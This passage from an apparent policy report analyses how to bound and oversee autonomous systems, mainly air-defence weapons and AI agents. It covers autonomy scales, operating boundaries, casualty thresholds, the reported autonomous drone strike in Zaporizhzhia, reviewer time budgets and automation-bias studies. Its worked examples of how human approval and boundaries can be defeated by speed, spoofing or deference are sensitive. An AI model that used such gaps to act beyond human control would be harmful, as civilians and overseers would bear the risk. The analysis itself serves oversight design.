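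The standard's treatment of displays is especially relevant to targeting software. If a screen shows an officer an instruction to act at once and the officer has no other source of information, the standard classes the software behind the screen as semi-autonomous, even though it cannot fire anything. Such software needs as much scrutiny as software that fires by itself.

However, the matrix shows only how much engineering work a design calls for, and someone with the necessary authority still has to decide whether the software may fire alone. An index of 1 means a lot of work, but under the standard it does not make the design unacceptable. A programme manager can even leave the work undone if that person formally accepts a high risk.

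An appendix to the standard suggests how to rate a software defect that engineers find along the way. They count the independent barriers that would still stand between the defect and a catastrophic or critical accident. With no barrier left, the risk is high. It is serious with one barrier, medium with two and low with three. A human action counts as one barrier, just as a mechanical interlock does. If the officer's approval is all that stands between a faulty classification and a launch, the defect is a serious risk. (Whether an approval deserves to count as much as an interlock depends on the time and information the officer has, which the section on human review takes up.)

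Organisations can adapt the procedure. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) allows a programme to change the list of analysis and testing tasks if both the buyer and the developer approve. An organisation's changes can also alter what a risk rating means. The U.S. Air Force's Arnold test complex combines the standard's medium and low risks into a single "low" category, which a squadron commander or director can approve. An improbable accident that could kill someone is rated medium under the standard but low at Arnold. Anyone judging a supplier's safety case therefore needs to know which version of the tables its engineers used.

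The procedure also suits conventional software better than machine learning. Engineers cannot learn from a neural network's code how it will classify an unfamiliar aircraft, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training. According to a 2023 conference briefing published by the NDIA, a US defence industry association, MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI and was under revision.

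Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reports from the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command that current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI. The office had begun to revise its rules, including the criteria for how much control software has. Mutuel also lists concerns that code analysis would miss, such as whether the training data cover the dangerous cases and whether the models used for testing are independent of those used for training. Passing every check for index 1 therefore justifies less confidence in an AI classifier than in a conventional program.

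### Levels for cars and AI agents

Outside the military, the best-known scale is J3016, which the engineering body SAE International publishes for road vehicles. It has six levels, from no automation to a car that can drive itself anywhere. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents and name each after the user's role.

| Level | Person in a car (SAE J3016) | User of an AI agent (Feng and colleagues) |
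|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drives, with warnings or momentary help at most | (no such level) |
| 1 | Drives, with help in either steering or speed | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Supervises while the car controls both | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over at any time |
| 3 | May stop watching the road but must take over on request | Consultant: gives direction and feedback, but may be unable to take over |
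| 4 | Need not take over while the car is inside its operating boundary | Approver: decides the questions that the agent refers |
| 5 | Need not take over anywhere | Observer: watches and can switch the agent off |

The word "approver" could mislead someone used to weapons that need approval for every shot. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an approver at the second-highest level of autonomy, where the agent does most of its work alone and refers only certain actions to the user. Their level 1 is closer to the strictest weapons policies, because the agent may suggest actions but carries out none until the user agrees. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work where someone must be accountable.

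Level numbers also mean different things on different scales, so a contract that permits "level 3 autonomy" without naming the scale could allow very different degrees of autonomy. A level 3 car drives itself until it signals that it needs help. On the Army scale that Mutuel presents, level 3 covers decisions made by AI, which a person can override at 3A but not at 3B. Mutuel expected the safety office to receive systems up to 3A. The control categories of MIL-STD-882E are numbered in the opposite direction, with category 1 the most autonomous.

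Even when the scale is named, a single number for a whole system doesn't show which functions it performs alone. Two air defence systems might both get a middling score, one because it finds targets automatically but leaves the firing to an officer, the other because an officer picks out tracks by eye and the system then fires without further approval. They would make very different errors. A single scale also wrongly implies that more automation must mean less human control. An officer whose system tracks every aircraft automatically has more control over the battle than one who has to search the sky with binoculars.

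Such scales can also make full autonomy look like the natural goal and every lower level a step toward it. In 2012 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board advised the department to stop using levels of autonomy, partly because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how it and the operator work together. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

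Autonomy scales are still useful for marking where a duty passes from a person to the system. Between SAE levels 2 and 3, for example, the car takes over watching the road from the driver, and a legislator can attach liability to that change. The SAE scale, J3016, works less well as a measure of safety. SAE presents it as a classification that implies no judgement of how well a car drives, and a level 4 shuttle may drive worse than the attendant it replaced.

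### Separating advice from execution

A more precise alternative to a level is a list of what the system may read, what it may change and which checks it cannot avoid. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, use such a list for AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They define each rung *k* of a ladder of autonomy as

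A_k = (read tools, write tools, gates)

Read tools let the agent look things up, while write tools let it change the network. Gates are checks it must pass first, such as a policy check, a person's approval or a trial on a small part of the network. Bilal and colleagues also distinguish proposing a change from making it, so an agent may draft a new configuration without permission to install it.

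In one example, an online service slows down after a routine software update. The agent looks up the recent changes, searches the logs and proposes to reverse the update. The proposal must pass the gates before it can affect the live service. If the agent has misunderstood the problem, it has only made a bad suggestion up to that point.

This boundary also matches the evidence. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 records published up to August 2026 and found comparatively strong support for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but the support became much less complete as agents came closer to changing configurations and running the network by themselves. Network failures seldom kill anyone directly, but power and water companies face the same choice. A sensible default would be to let an agent read and diagnose, and require separate evidence before it may operate a breaker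 or a valve.

Separating an advisory system from the weapon's controls fails if the system can reach those controls by another route. If an air defence system's classifier and launcher share a computer, and the classifier's software can send the launch command, the classifier is advisory only as long as its software doesn't send that command. Separation also gives little protection when officers approve a new name on a targeting list every few seconds.

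### Limits based on expected civilian deaths

Armed forces already tie a commander's authority to the number of civilians a strike may kill. Before a planned air strike, American planners prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian buildings. A computer model helps them choose the weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day that will do the most damage to the target with the fewest civilian casualties, according to a Human Rights Watch account in the ICRC's casebook. If the estimate is above a set number, the decision goes to someone more senior.

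During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes expected to kill more than about thirty civilians needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up*, recalled that planners could accept up to 29 civilian deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein, but at thirty had to ask Rumsfeld or President Bush. Human Rights Watch put the threshold at more than thirty. The two accounts differ only when exactly thirty deaths are expected, but a written limit should make clear who decides in that case.

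Such numbers later became known as non-combatant casualty cut-off values. Defense Daily reports that US forces used them widely in Iraq and Syria under President Obama, and that the Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018 with little public notice. In April 2016, USA Today reported that commanders in some areas could approve strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

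These thresholds show that an organisation can quickly link authority to severity in terms that everyone understands, but also that it can easily change the number. Sending a decision to a more senior official does not necessarily prevent the strike. Business Insider cites the journalist Andrew Cockburn's finding that officials almost always approved strikes on important targets that could kill that many people. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had sent Rumsfeld more than 50 proposals above the threshold, and that all were approved.

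A cut-off value for civilian deaths would need changes before it could limit an AI system. Planners estimate the deaths they foresee from hitting the intended target, so the estimate is little help when the target is wrong. In August 2021 an American drone in Kabul struck the car of an aid worker whom the crew had taken for a terrorist, and killed ten civilians. For an AI system, the estimate should count the deaths that would follow if the system had misidentified its target. A person would then have to decide on any shot that might hit an airliner, whatever confidence the software assigned to its identification.

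The other change needed is a limit on total deaths, in addition to the limit per strike. A limit of 29 deaths per strike allows 2,900 deaths in a hundred strikes. Human planners are slow, which keeps the total down somewhat, but software that may act alone whenever it expects no more than one death could do so thousands of times.

### Dividing the air defence system's work

For the hypothetical system near the city, the authority could divide the functions as follows. The steps come from the ten-step scale, and the index is based on one reasonable reading of the MIL-STD-882E matrix.

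| Function | What the system may do | Step | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Follows every aircraft by itself | 7 | 2, if a second radar can reveal its mistakes |
| Warning | Alerts the crew by itself | 7 | 1 |
| Classification | Recommends "hostile" or "civil" to the officer | 4 | 2, if the officer has independent information |
| Firing | Fires only after the officer approves | 5 | 2, if there are independent safeguards |

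The system has more freedom to warn than to fire, but warning has a stricter index because if the system fails to report a drone, the crew don't know that there is anything to check. A false warning takes up only some of their attention. The authority can therefore let the system warn without permission and set it to warn too often rather than too rarely, while still requiring the most thorough testing.

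The decision to fire remains the difficult one. If the classifier wrongly marks one civil track in a million as hostile, which is the supplier's best figure from the last section, the system will generate a request to shoot at an airliner once in ten years. To bring expected deaths down from ten a year to the authority's limit of 0.01, the officer would have to refuse 999 of every 1,000 such requests. Over the same ten years, the officer would also see about 1,000 correct requests to shoot at drones, and so would get little practice at spotting a mistaken one.

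The command to fire can go wrong in other ways too. Mutuel recommends system-theoretic process analysis, in which engineers consider four ways a command can be unsafe. This system could fail to fire at a drone, fire at an airliner, fire so late that the wreckage lands on the city, or keep firing after destroying the drone. An authority that considers these cases separately may find that some call for more autonomy. It could, for example, let the system cancel a shot by itself, even after the officer has approved it.

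A wrong shot is a hundred times as deadly as a missed drone, so cancelling the shot is better whenever the chance that the target is a civil aircraft exceeds about 1%. An enemy who learned of this rule could make its drones transmit false airliner signals so that the system would not fire. If every drone got through this way, the city would be no safer than with no air defence.

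## Limiting where, when and against what the system may act

So far, the officer at the hypothetical air defence site has to approve every shot. The authority could let the system fire without approval in situations where mistakes would be rare or would kill few people, if it can identify those situations in advance. An operating boundary defines them, and outside it the system must get the officer's approval or hold fire.

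### What each limit buys

Expected deaths depend on exposure, the error rate and the deaths per error, and each kind of limit works mainly on one of these.

| Limit | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A driverless shuttle keeps to one campus | Fewer occasions for error |
| Duration | A weapon switches itself off after 20 minutes | Fewer occasions, in conditions close to those the commander checked |
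| Type of target or task | A prescribing program only renews drugs on a fixed list | Fewer occasions, and fewer kinds of error |
| Number of engagements | A gun stops after one burst until an officer has looked | One fault cannot repeat itself |
| Speed or force | A grid controller may cut only a small share of the supply | Fewer deaths per error |
| Presence of civilians | A robot blows up old shells only after police have emptied the street | Fewer deaths per error, perhaps none |

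Limits on duration work well when danger comes in bursts. Suppose all the hostile drones near the invented city arrive in raids that add up to 20 hours a year. At ordinary traffic levels, the radar tracks about 230 civil aircraft in those hours, compared with 100,000 in the whole year. If the system may fire by itself only during raids, the tolerable error rate rises from one in a billion to one in 2.3 million. However, a person has to declare that a raid has begun, because the limit would achieve very little if the system could declare one itself.

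Limiting a car's speed allows it to avoid some people it would otherwise have hit, and it hits the rest less hard. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 3.4 metres from 25 km/h. Brian Tefft estimated for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in 2011 that a pedestrian's risk of death is about 10% when hit by a car at 37 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h.

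Limiting the number of engagements reduces the harm a repeating fault can do, but it is also the hardest limit to keep during a large attack. If the system may fire three times before an officer has to check it, stopping the other seven drones in a raid of ten depends on the officer.

A boundary may lower the error rate as well, because engineers can test a narrow set of conditions more thoroughly. A shuttle that drives the same two-kilometre loop all day passes through the same junctions thousands of times a year. But the hardest cases can also fall inside the boundary, as in the air defence example below.

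### Limits proposed for weapons

According to the US military's 2021 safety guide, unmanned systems perform particular functions autonomously, but none is fully autonomous. The guide recommends five kinds of bounds, set separately for each function that matters for safety: human approval, human oversight, and limits on how long the function may run, where it may run, and how far it may steer or otherwise move the vehicle ("dynamic control"). Where nobody can approve or watch the function, the guide recommends software checks that hold it to the limits on time, space and movement.

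This list leaves out the type of target and the presence of civilians. Under a separate precept in the guide, a system should select and engage only targets that an authorised person has "predefined". That word is open to interpretation. An officer who picks out one radar station has predefined a target, but an officer who launches a drone with software trained to find propane tanks arguably has too.

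*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a US Department of Defense directive, contains the main American rule on time and area. Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before it continues. If it has lost its radio link, it can't obtain that input, so in practice it has to end the engagement.

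Scharre (2023) noted that the geographic limit was new to this text, since the previous version had mentioned only time, and that the requirement had softened from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence". The clause contains no numbers and depends entirely on what the commander intends. A commander could comply with it whether they wanted a weapon to search a single airfield for five minutes or a whole province for a day.

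The Department of Defense's superseded text was more concrete about one limit. It allowed weapons under human supervision to select and engage targets to defend manned bases and vehicles against attacks that were urgent or came in overwhelming numbers, but not to select humans as targets. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle could engage only targets that an operator had already selected.

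The ICRC has asked for stricter limits since 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and also those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second prohibition could cover a great deal. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that many AI weapons are black boxes whose choices nobody can fully predict. For autonomous weapons outside these two groups, the ICRC proposes a combination of limits:

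- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can still exercise judgement over a specific attack
- on the situations of use, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- on how people and machine work together, so that someone can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time

The legal phrase "military by nature" covers objects such as battle tanks and warships, which are military objects however they are being used. A bridge or a petrol station becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use. A drone's camera can't establish some facts about use, such as who buys a petrol station's fuel.

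The American documents let the commander choose the place, whereas the ICRC's example would exclude any place with civilians in it. A strict reading of the ICRC's example would prevent the hypothetical air defence system from firing by itself, because it is beside a city and airliners use the same airspace. A defender of such systems would answer that the drones endanger those same civilians. The disagreement is largely about whether an authority can set a boundary narrow enough to protect civilians who are already inside it.

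### Where a driverless car may drive

Car developers call a system's operating boundary its operational design domain. J3016, the standard that sets out the six levels of driving automation, defines this as the conditions the system is designed for, which can include the region, weather, time of day and road features.

In June 2022 a California regulator allowed the company Cruise to charge passengers for driverless rides on selected streets in San Francisco. The cars could operate only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles per hour, and they were barred from driving in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in any hail, sleet or snow. Restricting the service to night also meant that the cars would encounter fewer people on the street.

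The first UN regulation on level 3 driving, which took effect in 2021, allowed a car to keep its lane by itself at up to 60 km/h, but only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. Much of this protection is physical, since a fence keeps pedestrians off a motorway whether or not the car's software can recognise them.

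The system also needs a rule for what to do when it reaches a boundary. A level 4 car that is about to leave its domain, perhaps because fog is coming in, can pull over and stop, but an armed drone in flight cannot. The DoD guide recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, but a drone with only enough range for a one-way trip has to come down somewhere with its warhead. An enemy may also try to lure a drone outside its boundary, a problem carmakers seldom face.

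### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone that killed them had been working without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, which comes from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators.

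The drones were Molniyas, which resemble small model aeroplanes, and about six flew together. According to the investigators, an operator would program a Molniya to fly to a particular place, in this case the petrol station, and it could stay on course using stored images of the terrain. On the final stretch, software trained to recognise propane tanks would pick the exact target.

One drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by without reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and the blast scattered shrapnel. The victims were running for shelter, Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser*. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student,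 Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Before the toll reached three, officials had counted two dead and nine injured, Шподарева (2026) reported that day in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*.

Several findings suggest that the drones were autonomous. They carried cameras but no antennas to contact an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars. The memory was not encrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images and code that they said listed the kinds of object the drone would attack. Until then, according to Meduza, the two sides had used machine vision on a large scale only in the final stage of an attack, to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*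 that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

This evidence has gaps. The investigators belong to one side in the war. They showed the reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering, but does not establish what the software was doing in the seconds before the crash.

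If the account is right, most kinds of boundary would not have helped. A limit on duration makes no difference to a drone already on the last stretch of its planned flight. An area limit around the petrol station would not have helped either, because the drone exploded next to it. Nor would a limit on the number of strikes, because each drone could strike only once. The software already limited the type of target, and none of these accounts suggests that it misidentified a person as a propane tank. The drone flew into a building, so a better classifier would probably not have saved anyone.

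Limits on force might have helped, since a smaller warhead throws less shrapnel. DoD's guide also advises operators to energise weapons as late as possible. A fuze that stayed safe until the drone had a clear path to a tank might have prevented the warhead from exploding in the crash, unless the drone was already close enough for the fuze to be live. A pilot with a video link might have seen the people and steered away, though pilots also crash drones into walls.

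Two of the ICRC's limits would clearly have prevented the deaths by ruling out the mission before launch. One restricts targets to objects that are military by nature, which excludes the gas tanks of a petrol station, and the other restricts the system's use to places without civilians. Neither would have required a drone that could count people.

These operators probably would not have accepted such limits. Russian forces hit petrol stations in both the Zaporizhzhia and Kharkiv regions that morning (Костенко, *Окупанти зрання атакували АЗС у Запоріжжі та Харкові, є постраждалі*, 2026). Another drone attack on a petrol station in the city killed one person and injured three (УНН, *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье*, 9 July 2026). Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. If the operators meant to blow up propane at a civilian petrol station, a drone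 that flew perfectly might have killed more people than the one that crashed. The choice of target would then be misuse, and only the crash would be an error. An operating boundary restrains people who want to spare civilians or whose superiors make them do so.

### How boundaries fail

A limit on the type of target depends on something sensors can detect, which is often a proxy for what the commander cares about. For example, a propane tank may be a proxy for the enemy's fuel supply. Engineers can make the software better at finding tanks, but that won't help it tell whose they are. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose "a target category, not a victim".

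Geographic boundaries are also proxies, and they can be wrong when the data behind them is outdated. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people, most of them children. As Moffett recounts, a US inquiry found that targeting data still marked the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the outdated data and not the technology. A drone did not choose the target in this case, but a weapon confined to the compound by the same data would have been permitted to strike the school, because the data placed the school inside the boundary.

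Sometimes the limit on area is the only protection anyone has. About two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, they were probably the first people to die in this way. He quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". That was true within the selected area, where a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender would have had no better chance of surviving than anyone else.

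A commander can check such a field before launch, but the check soon goes out of date. If the nearest road is two kilometres away, someone driving at 50 km/h could reach the field in less than two and a half minutes, so the commander can count on it staying empty for only about that long. If the weapon searches for an hour, anyone driving at that speed from within 50 kilometres could arrive. A limit on area therefore does little to protect civilians without a limit on duration, which should depend on how quickly they could get there rather than on battery life.

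Jamming makes it harder to limit what a drone does, because once the drone has lost its link, only the decisions people made before launch constrain it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that nobody may be able to establish afterwards what it saw or attacked. Armed forces want autonomy partly because their enemies jam radio links, so the weapons that most need an accurate boundary often cannot have it corrected in flight.

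A system can also be wrong about whether it is inside. A weapon that navigates by satellite may leave its area when an enemy broadcasts false signals. One that compares camera images with stored pictures of the terrain may go astray over fresh snow, or where shelling has flattened the landmarks. If the same sensor steers the weapon and checks the boundary, the error conceals itself, because the weapon's own log will place it inside the area the whole time. (Independent checks come up under automatic limits.)

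### Low, slow tracks near the city

Suppose the authority near the invented city lets the system fire by itself only at low, slow tracks, while the officer must still approve shots at all others. Propeller-driven attack drones often fly low and slowly, and airliners seldom do. The low, slow tracks include 80 of the year's 100 hostile drones but only 100 of the 100,000 civil tracks, all of them light aircraft with four people aboard.

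The authority's limit is still 0.01 expected deaths a year, so the tolerable error rate becomes

0.01 / (100 × 4) = 0.000025

or one wrong shot per 40,000 civil tracks, instead of one per billion. The boundary cuts exposure by a factor of 1,000 and the deaths per error by a factor of 25, which together make the tolerable rate 25,000 times higher. At that rate the system would shoot down a light aircraft about once in 400 years.

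The authority could go further and close the low airspace to light aircraft. If nine pilots in ten comply, ten civil tracks a year remain.

| When the system may fire by itself | Civil tracks a year | People aboard each | Tolerable rate of wrong shots | Hostile drones inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in a billion | 100 |
| Only during raids, 20 hours a year | 230 | 100 | 1 in 2.3 million | 100 |
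| Only at low, slow tracks | 100 | 4 | 1 in 40,000 | 80 |
| Only at low, slow tracks, with light aircraft banned | 10 | 4 | 1 in 4,000 | 80 |

Engineers can hope to test a rate of one in 40,000. Nobody could collect a billion recordings of light aircraft, but engineers could collect many thousands from other airfields.

Defenders have good reason to want automatic fire at this class of target. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian developer argues that a computer-guided interceptor can spot a target sooner than a person can. Such interceptors could help against Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said at the time that no complete system of this kind existed yet, although some devices had parts of it. Ukrainian developers were cautious about defences that rely entirely on AI.

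The authority has to compare the new limit with the error rate for light aircraft. The supplier's best figure, one wrong shot per million civil tracks, is 25 times lower than the limit, but it is an average over all civil traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is airliners, and a light aircraft looks much more like a drone than an airliner does. At the supplier's rate, 100,000 tracks a year would produce one wrong shot in ten years. If every one of those shots hits a light aircraft, the error rate for light aircraft is one in 1,000, which is 40 times the limit. The supplier's average can't rule this out, so the authority needs a separate test on light aircraft.

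The boundary also depends on the radar's estimates of height and speed. An airliner about to land is low and may be flying at 70 metres per second, not far above the 50 of a propeller drone. Suppose the radar wrongly places one airliner in 1,000 in the low, slow class. About 100 airliners a year then enter it, with 100 people aboard each, and the calculation changes to

0.01 / (100 × 4 + 100 × 100) = about 1 in a million

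The boundary has lost most of its benefit. If the radar misplaced more than four airliners a year, or about one in 25,000, airliners would add more to the expected deaths than light aircraft do. The authority might exclude the runway approach from the area of automatic fire, but that would create a corridor where drones can fly without the system automatically firing at them.

An enemy would look for such gaps. In Directive 3000.09, DoD requires confidence that a weapon will work against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. The simplest countermeasure here is to fly higher. If half of the 80 drones do so, the system can deal with only 40 by itself, and the officer has 60 to judge each year instead of 20. The extra 40 would fly at heights where the radar also detects airliners.

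## Giving a human reviewer the time and information to stop an error

The officer must still approve shots at those 60 drones and refuse 999 of every 1,000 mistaken requests to shoot at an airliner. An officer who approves every request satisfies a rule requiring a human in the loop but prevents none of the deaths that mistaken requests would cause.

### What makes approval a real check

A reviewer can be relied on to stop errors only under four conditions:

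- The reviewer has enough time to examine the case.
- The reviewer has information that does not depend on the machine's conclusion.
- The reviewer may refuse without anyone else's consent.
- Refusing carries no penalty, even if the refusal turns out to be a mistake.

An air defence officer could check the system's conclusion against independent information, such as a flight plan, an answer to a radio call or data from a second radar. If the screen shows only the word "hostile" and a confidence score, the officer has nothing to compare with that conclusion.

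Even a little extra work can discourage a reviewer from refusing a shot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If approving a shot takes one key and refusing it takes a written explanation, a busy officer has a reason to approve. Rewards can have the same effect. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that some military targeting interfaces set high quotas for hits and award points that bring a unit more weapons. Refusing a shot then makes it harder for the unit to meet its quota and earn weapons.

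Officers may also have learned to fear holding fire. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy removed the ship's captain from command. A year later, in the same waters, the captain of the USS Vincennes had to decide whether to fire on an unknown aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, said afterwards that the captain thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fighting, and never received it. Someone who needs proof that a target is harmless will fire when in doubt, so near the invented city, where wrong shots are far deadlier than missed drones, the authority should usually require proof that the target is hostile.

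### How many seconds are left

Suppose the radar first sees a drone 3 kilometres away. At 50 metres per second, the drone arrives in 60 seconds. The system takes 15 seconds to identify it and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, so 25 seconds remain for the officer's approval:

60 − 15 − 20 = 25

If the officer needs 20 seconds to check a flight plan and decide, there is time for one drone. When five arrive together, the officer approves the first shot with five seconds to spare and would finish considering the second 15 seconds too late. The other four get through. (The section on costs counts the lives lost to such delays.)

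The result is sensitive to each assumption, as the table shows for five drones that arrive together.

| Situation | Seconds for approval | Drones cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, drones seen at 3 km | 25 | 1 |
| The same, but the interceptor must hit at least 500 m away | 15 | 0 |
| Two officers, drones seen at 3 km | 25 | 2 |
| One officer, drones seen at 6 km | 85 | 4 |
| One officer, drones seen at 10 km | 165 | 5 |
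| One officer who takes 5 seconds per drone, drones seen at 3 km | 25 | 5 |

A longer-range radar helps the officer more than a second officer would. If the drones came 20 seconds apart, one officer could clear all five even at 3 kilometres. The officer could also approve the five as a group, but would then also approve any airliner that the system had wrongly included.

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposed that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt, so the rule might not apply to the invented system. A legal minimum would stop a manufacturer from giving the operator only half a second. But an authority that adopted five seconds as the normal allowance, as in the last row, would clear all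 five drones on paper while giving up most of the check, because five seconds is barely enough to read a flight number.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time, people may accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a shot at an airliner because the system recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a drone because the system gave no warning.

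In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people to play drone operators and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on every image marked it as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

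The robot's opinions were random, and it had told participants at the start that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but when the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their final answers were right. In a second, online experiment with 423 people, participants changed their answer in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

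These participants had little of the information a reviewer needs. They could not look at the symbol again, and they were not told whether their earlier answers had been right. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who half remembers a symbol and believes that a partner remembers it better has good reason to defer. None of the participants were recruited for military experience, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real targeting. The percentages therefore do not reliably predict how often officers would defer, but they are a good reason not to ask anyone to approve a strike without independent information.

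People's own accounts of their behaviour are more reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. However, people may defer to a machine without noticing, and they are probably more sceptical of its advice on a moral dilemma than of its identification of an aircraft.

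In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task whose answer they could check. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

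Among people with an AI adviser, those with a middling background in AI changed their answers most often, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. An officer who has taken a short introductory course could therefore trust the system more than one who has taken none. But these figures include people who rightly changed a wrong answer, so they measure how often people relied on the AI rather than how often doing so led to an error.

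In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier aircraft, the predicted chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the adviser had been extensively tested than if it was still being tested, but this made little difference to the public. Military training may explain these results, but the cadets also took part three years after the public, when many more people had used AI.

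The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include cases where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change.

An AI's advice can lead experts into error too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI generally improved their performance, but in about 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

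If the air defence officer resisted wrong advice as well as the cadets did and approved 8.3% of the system's requests to shoot at airliners, expected deaths would fall from ten a year to 0.83. That is still 83 times the authority's limit.

A real officer might do worse than the cadets, whose adviser was wrong about half the time, because the officer sees about a thousand correct requests for each wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software is still worth having. If the supplier made the system's errors ten times rarer and the officer came to trust it so much that they approved half of those errors, expected deaths would be 0.5 a year. But the authority could not estimate deaths by multiplying the new error rate by the officer's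 old one, because the officer might miss a larger share of errors once the system improved.

### Correct data that the crew misread

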